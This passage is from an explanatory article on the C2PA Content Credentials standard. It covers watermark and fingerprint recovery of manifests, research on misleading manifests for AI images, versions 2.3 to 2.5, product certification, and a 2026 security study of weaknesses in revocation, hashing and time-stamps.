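The mismatch is unavoidable because the platform has changed nearly every byte of the photo and C2PA forbids using a soft binding as a hard binding. Under the definitions in 2.1, the recovered manifest can be trusted even though the photo the reader sees is not a valid asset. The browser can report that a trusted signer made the manifest for a photo with this watermark, but that the current file is not the one the signer hashed.

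The mismatch doesn't show what changed, but the reader can look for edits by comparing the photo with the recovered manifest's thumbnail, if there is one. A program can make a similar comparison with a fingerprint. If another editing program uses the photo as an ingredient, version 2.2 has fields where that program can record that it recovered the manifest through a soft binding.

Recovery can also help when a file already has a manifest. In one of C2PA's examples, Mallory replaces the manifest on Alice's photo with his own but leaves her watermark in place. A reader who looks up the watermark finds Alice's manifest and can compare the two. In another example, Mallory makes Alice's watermark unreadable, adds a new one and registers a false manifest for it. The lookup then leads to Mallory's manifest, and the reader's only clue is that it was signed by Mallory rather than by Alice.

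### Watermarks and fingerprints compared

Both methods can produce false matches. C2PA's definition of a fingerprint includes near duplicates, so a fingerprint can identify a compressed copy, but two photographers standing side by side could also take pictures with similar fingerprints. A watermark can carry a unique identifier for each picture, but someone may copy the watermark from one picture to another. As a defence, C2PA suggests storing a fingerprint of the original in the manifest. Software that finds the manifest through the watermark then compares that fingerprint with the picture it has.

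A watermark is easier to lose than a fingerprint. Watermarks designed for robustness usually survive compression and resizing, but Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) cite a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible image watermarks. A fingerprint has no added signal to remove, so someone who wants to defeat it has to change the picture enough that the algorithm no longer recognises it. A fingerprint can also identify pictures that were already published without a watermark, provided that someone puts their fingerprints and manifests in a repository.

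Both methods need a repository to recover a manifest. A watermark can still carry a simple message without one, such as that a particular company's AI generated the image, but a fingerprint means nothing until software finds a match for it. The API also allows a program to upload the whole file for the repository to match (`/matches/byContent`), which is convenient but gives the repository a copy of the picture. Even a search by identifier can reveal which picture someone is checking, a problem that doesn't arise when the manifest is in the file.

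### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

An AI tool may watermark an image that later receives a manifest with no mention of AI. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software would detect this mismatch. The researchers generated 500 images with the model Stable Diffusion XL and made seven sets from them, 3,500 test images in all. One set had neither a watermark nor a manifest. The other six had Pixel Seal, a 256-bit watermark from Meta. Of these six, one had no manifest, one had a manifest that disclosed the use of AI, and four had a manifest that recorded only an edit in a photo editor. Before signing three of those four sets, the researchers compressed the images, cropped and resized them, or simulated a screenshot.

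All 2,000 misleading manifests passed the cryptographic checks. The researchers also submitted one image to Content Credentials Verify, the Content Authenticity Initiative's public checking site. With the honest manifest, the site labelled the image as AI-generated. With the misleading one, it labelled the image as human-edited and didn't mention AI. It also warned that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made the certificate themselves. In version 2.1's terminology, their manifests were valid but not trusted. A certificate from a recognised authority would have removed the warning without resolving the contradiction.

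Nemecek and colleagues propose that software read both signals and compare them:

| Manifest | No AI watermark found | AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or invalid | No evidence from either | Evidence of AI, but no record |
| Valid, discloses AI | Only the manifest to go on | The two agree |
| Valid, doesn't disclose AI | Only the manifest to go on | The two contradict each other |

The check classified all 3,500 images correctly. It counted a watermark as present if at least 192 of the 256 bits (75%) matched. In the worst case after cropping, compression or the simulated screenshot, about 231 bits matched. If the bits read from an unmarked image were random, 128 would match on average, with a standard deviation of 8, so the threshold is eight standard deviations above that average.

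The perfect score mostly reflects how well Pixel Seal survived, because the classification follows from the table once the software has read the watermark and the manifest correctly. The researchers used only one watermark and tested no genuine photographs, so the experiment doesn't show how the check would perform on the mix of files a newsroom receives. Their published template for the misleading manifest lists only the action `c2pa.edited`, although C2PA has required either `c2pa.created` or `c2pa.opened` in standard manifests since 2.1. A strict validator might therefore reject such a manifest, but that rule doesn't involve looking for a watermark.

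A contradiction also doesn't show which signal is wrong. The signer may have concealed the use of AI, or someone may have copied an AI watermark onto a real photograph to discredit it. The researchers suggest that C2PA could require signing software to check for existing watermarks before it issues a manifest. To do this reliably, each program would need a working detector for every watermark in common use, whereas the experiment needed only one.

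## Versions 2.3 to 2.5 (December 2025 to October 2026): new file types, product certification and outside criticism

The three latest versions extended Content Credentials to live video, plain text and AI model files. C2PA launched a product certification programme in 2025 and closed its interim trust list at the end of that year. In April 2026, an outside research team concluded that the standard did not meet its security goals.

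### Live video

C2PA (2026) dates version 2.3 to December 2025 in its version history and to 5 January 2026 on the title page. The largest addition is support for live video. Version 1.0 already let a viewer check a video while it was still arriving, but the signer needed the complete video first, because the signed manifest holds hashes that cover all of it. A broadcaster could not sign the video of a football match this way until the match ended.

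Streaming services send video in segments, usually a few seconds long, and version 2.3 has two ways to sign a stream segment by segment. In the simpler one, every segment carries its own manifest. The other uses session keys, which are temporary keys for a stream:

1. Before the broadcast, the encoder creates a pair of session keys, puts the public key in a manifest and signs the manifest with its ordinary certificate.
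2. When the encoder finishes a segment, it hashes the segment and signs the result with the private session key.
3. The viewer's player checks the manifest once, then uses the public key to check each segment as it arrives.

The signed data must also include each segment's position in the stream, for example as a sequence number, because valid signatures on every segment don't show that the segments are in the right order or that none is missing.

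Session keys also use less bandwidth than putting a manifest in every segment. Unified Streaming's *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party* (2026) reports an overhead of 0.56% in a demonstration with session keys, against about 5% in earlier work that put a manifest in every segment of video below 1.5 megabits per second. For a two-second segment at 1.5 megabits per second, which is about 375,000 bytes, the overhead would be 2,100 bytes instead of 18,750. The percentages come from separate tests, so the saving for a particular stream may differ.

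### Plain text, external data and version declarations

A plain text file has no metadata field for a manifest, so version 2.3 puts the manifest in the text itself as a run of Unicode variation selectors. These invisible characters normally select a form of the character before them. Unicode has 256 of them, so each can represent one possible value of a byte. Most take four bytes in UTF-8, the usual text encoding, which makes a 10,000-byte manifest nearly 40,000 bytes long. Software that strips invisible characters from pasted text would also strip the manifest.

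A manifest can also point to information stored elsewhere. A cloud data assertion includes a hash of the outside data, so an application that fetches the data can tell whether it has changed. The external reference assertion, new in 2.3, can give an address without a hash. The signature then protects only the address, and whoever runs the server can change the contents later. In its launch announcement, C2PA (2026) describes pointing to "trusted information sources stored in the cloud", but without a hash a reader cannot confirm that such a source still holds what the signer saw. Validators don't fetch either kind of outside data during ordinary validation.

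Version 2.3 also lets a program list edits among its gathered assertions, so it can include another component's record of an edit without presenting that record as its own statement. C2PA recommends stating whether a list of edits is complete. Without that statement, a list that shows only a crop doesn't rule out other changes.

A claim generator may now declare which version of the specification it followed (`specVersion`). A program that checks an ingredient can also record the specification version, trust list and trust list version it used. For example, an editing program may have accepted a camera's certificate in 2025 under a list that C2PA has since closed. Someone who later gets a different result can see that the lists differed and need not suspect that the program made an error.

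### What a validator has to support

When C2PA deprecates a feature, claim generators must stop writing it, but validators should normally still read it. A validator needs to support only one version of the specification. It may ignore features from versions it doesn't support and process the rest of the manifest. C2PA asks developers to tell users when their software has processed only part of a manifest.

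A validator can ignore an unfamiliar description of a scene with little harm, but the result can change if it ignores a hard binding. For example, a validator that supports only version 2.0 might receive a video whose only hash uses the method added in 2.1. If it ignores that hash, it will treat the video as having a standard manifest without a hard binding, which it would presumably reject. A newer validator could accept the same video, even though both followed the rules.

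### Versions 2.4 and 2.5

Version 2.4 (April 2026) added an assertion about the use of AI, `c2pa.ai-disclosure`. Signers could already state that a trained model had generated an image. According to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026), the new assertion can also record the model's provenance, the scientific domain and the degree of human oversight. Signers can put the prompt, reference images and seed value in the manifest as ingredients.

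C2PA released version 2.5 on 9 October 2026. By then, the specification covered several formats missing from the list in 2.3, including HTML pages, web archives, MIDI music files and Parquet data tables. It also covered two AI model formats, ONNX and SafeTensors. According to the Docs.rs documentation for *c2pa-ml*, a third-party tool, the manifest goes into the model file's metadata as encoded text, so the usual software can still load the model. The hard binding can show whether anyone has changed the file since the signer released it.

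The specification has no method for GGUF, a format people often use to run models on their own computers. The tool can put a manifest in a GGUF file, but it can't create a hard binding because C2PA hasn't defined which bytes to exclude. Converting a model to GGUF also changes its bytes, so the original hash would not match anyway. Whoever converts the model would need to sign a new manifest that lists the original as an ingredient.

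The current specification also supports ML-DSA, a signature algorithm designed to resist quantum computers, which could eventually forge signatures made with the older algorithms. The US standards agency NIST published ML-DSA as a federal standard in August 2024.

C2PA has also sought to make its specification an international standard. In August 2024, it reported sending the draft of version 2.1 to a committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for fast-track approval (C2PA, 2024). In April 2026, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) still described C2PA as an industry effort, not an international standard. C2PA has revised the specification four times since 2.1, so an ISO standard based on that draft would lack support for live video and other later features.

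### Certified products and the trust list

Versions before 2.2 relied by default on certificates made for e-mail or document signing. Version 2.2 added a certificate purpose for signing claims, `c2pa-kp-claimSigning`, and restricted the C2PA Trust List to certificates that include it. E-mail certificates are no longer accepted under that list, although users can still accept them under their own lists.

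The conformance programme controls who gets onto the C2PA Trust List. C2PA introduced the programme in June 2025 and launched it fully in October. It certifies products and certificate authorities, and assigns claim generators an assurance level based on their security, with Level 2 currently the highest. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* presents the programme as a way to make products behave consistently, and points to a public list of those that have passed.

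Before the programme, many products relied on the C2PA Interim Trust List, which C2PA closed on 31 December 2025. Certificates from the interim list remain in use, including in Adobe Photoshop and Leica's cameras, and some are valid for years. Google Search accepts both lists.

Most certified products implement version 2.2, including Google's Gemini and Pixel Camera, the ProofMode camera app and the media service Cloudinary. OpenAI's image tools are certified for version 2.4.

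No dedicated camera is certified. Canon, Leica, Nikon and Sony remain outside the programme, and Canon and Sony have their own trust lists. The holder of a Sony certificate can use it to sign any file, so the certificate alone doesn't prove that a picture came from a Sony camera. Proving that also requires Sony's proprietary signature, which only Sony's cloud service can check.

A validator that uses only the C2PA Trust List can therefore report an image from Gemini as trusted and a photo from a Leica as valid but not trusted. The result describes the signers correctly, and Gemini's manifest can disclose that AI made the image. But a reader who sees only the word "trusted" could easily think the AI image is the more authentic one.

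### The April 2026 security study

Golaszewski and colleagues work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the company Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency. They identified two security properties that the specification claims and three more that they considered essential. They concluded that C2PA achieved none of the five.

| Property | Claimed by C2PA? | What it requires |
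|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Yes | Validators detect changes to the Content Credential |
| Weak file integrity | Yes | Validators detect changes to the bytes covered by the hash |
| Time-stamp agreement | No | The claim generator and the validator agree on the time-stamp |
| Validator consistency | No | Validators with the same version and trust lists reach the same result |
| Strong file integrity | No | Validators detect changes to any byte in the file |

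The argument against the two claimed properties is mainly about revocation. A certificate authority can revoke a certificate before it expires, for instance if someone steals the key. Since version 2.1, a manifest has been valid only if the signer's certificate has not been revoked, but C2PA doesn't require validators to check for revocation. Someone with a stolen key can therefore sign a forgery that passes validation even after the certificate is revoked.

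C2PA made the revocation check optional to protect privacy. It permits only the Online Certificate Status Protocol, in which software queries the certificate authority about a single certificate. If each camera has its own certificate, the query can reveal whose pictures somebody is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that revocation lists, which C2PA forbids validators to use, would be more private because a validator can download a whole list and look up the certificate itself.

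Version 2.2 partly fixed this by letting a program store revocation information in an update manifest, so a validator doesn't have to request it. This helps with honest signers, but information stored before a revocation won't show it, and a forger has no reason to add a later record.

Nikon revoked the Z6 III's certificate in 2025 after a user got the camera to sign an AI image. Adobe's certified Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid. Another certified validator reported it as invalid but didn't mention the revocation.

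The researchers say the revocation gap defeats all five properties, which is true for an attacker who can sign with a compromised key. An attacker without one still can't alter the signed contents of a manifest, or the bytes covered by its hash, without causing a mismatch.

### Bytes left out of the hash

How strongly a hash protects a file's integrity depends on which bytes it excludes. In version 1.0, exclusions mainly served to skip the manifest. Version 2.2 explicitly allowed byte-range hashes to leave out ordinary metadata and introduced exclusions into hashing by named segments. Version 2.3 added exclusion ranges to the named-segment method to make it more flexible. These changes moved C2PA away from the study's recommendation to protect the entire file.

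Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts the GPS location in an excluded range. The researchers changed the location in one of its photos, and ProofMode's certified validator displayed the false location without detecting the change. The exclusion lets a photographer delete the location later without breaking the hash. A signed location in a separate assertion could also be removed later, through redaction, and the researchers propose another method that uses additional signatures. Even without either change, software could avoid the false impression by showing signed and unsigned metadata separately.

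### Time-stamps and expired certificates

A time-stamp covers the signature, but nothing the signer signs refers to the time-stamp, so someone can replace a genuine time-stamp with another. An honest time-stamping authority certifies only the current time, so the replacement can make a photo look newer but not older. Someone could use this to present an old war photograph as today's.

The study also describes an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, though the file was unchanged. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. A trusted time-stamp normally prevents this problem, so the way organisations use the standard may be partly to blame.

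### Certification and C2PA's response

Golaszewski and colleagues found that version 0.1 of the conformance programme certified products without technical review. Companies largely report their own compliance, nobody inspects the source code, and the programme sets no security requirements for validators. The two validators that gave contradictory results for the Nikon image were both certified, which is evidence against the Content Authenticity Initiative's claim that the programme earns confidence through "verifiable behavior".

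The researchers' full analysis covers version 2.2. They report that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, while version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. One of the adopted suggestions may be the `specVersion` field, since the researchers attribute some of the contradictory results to missing version numbers. The field is optional, so it can't remove the problem. C2PA's news page lists no reply to the study between its publication in April and the end of July 2026.

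The researchers consider C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Their advice is reasonable where someone has a strong motive to forge a record. The weaknesses matter less when an AI company labels its own images, because the company isn't trying to make them look like photographs.

### Trust in the device

A certified app still depends on the phone that runs it. In August 2026, Buchanan published an AI-generated image with a manifest that identified it as an unedited photo from Google's Pixel Camera, an app certified at Assurance Level 2 (*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, 2026). Google acknowledged the weakness but considered a fix infeasible.

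The iPhone 18 Pro, announced in September 2026, moves signing closer to the camera sensor by signing the pixel data at the time of capture. Apple says this makes it easy to verify "exactly what the camera sensor saw". Gregory (2026) welcomed the feature in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, having argued for more than a decade that cameras should have one. Gregory's organisation, WITNESS, helped develop the tools that became ProofMode.

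A C2PA validator relies on the claim generator to describe an image's origin accurately, and on a phone the claim generator may be an app. With Reference Image, the reader relies more on Apple's capture system and less on software that handles the picture later. Its signature covers the moment of capture, whereas a C2PA manifest can also record later edits. A photograph of a screen would still pass verification, as it can with a C2PA camera.
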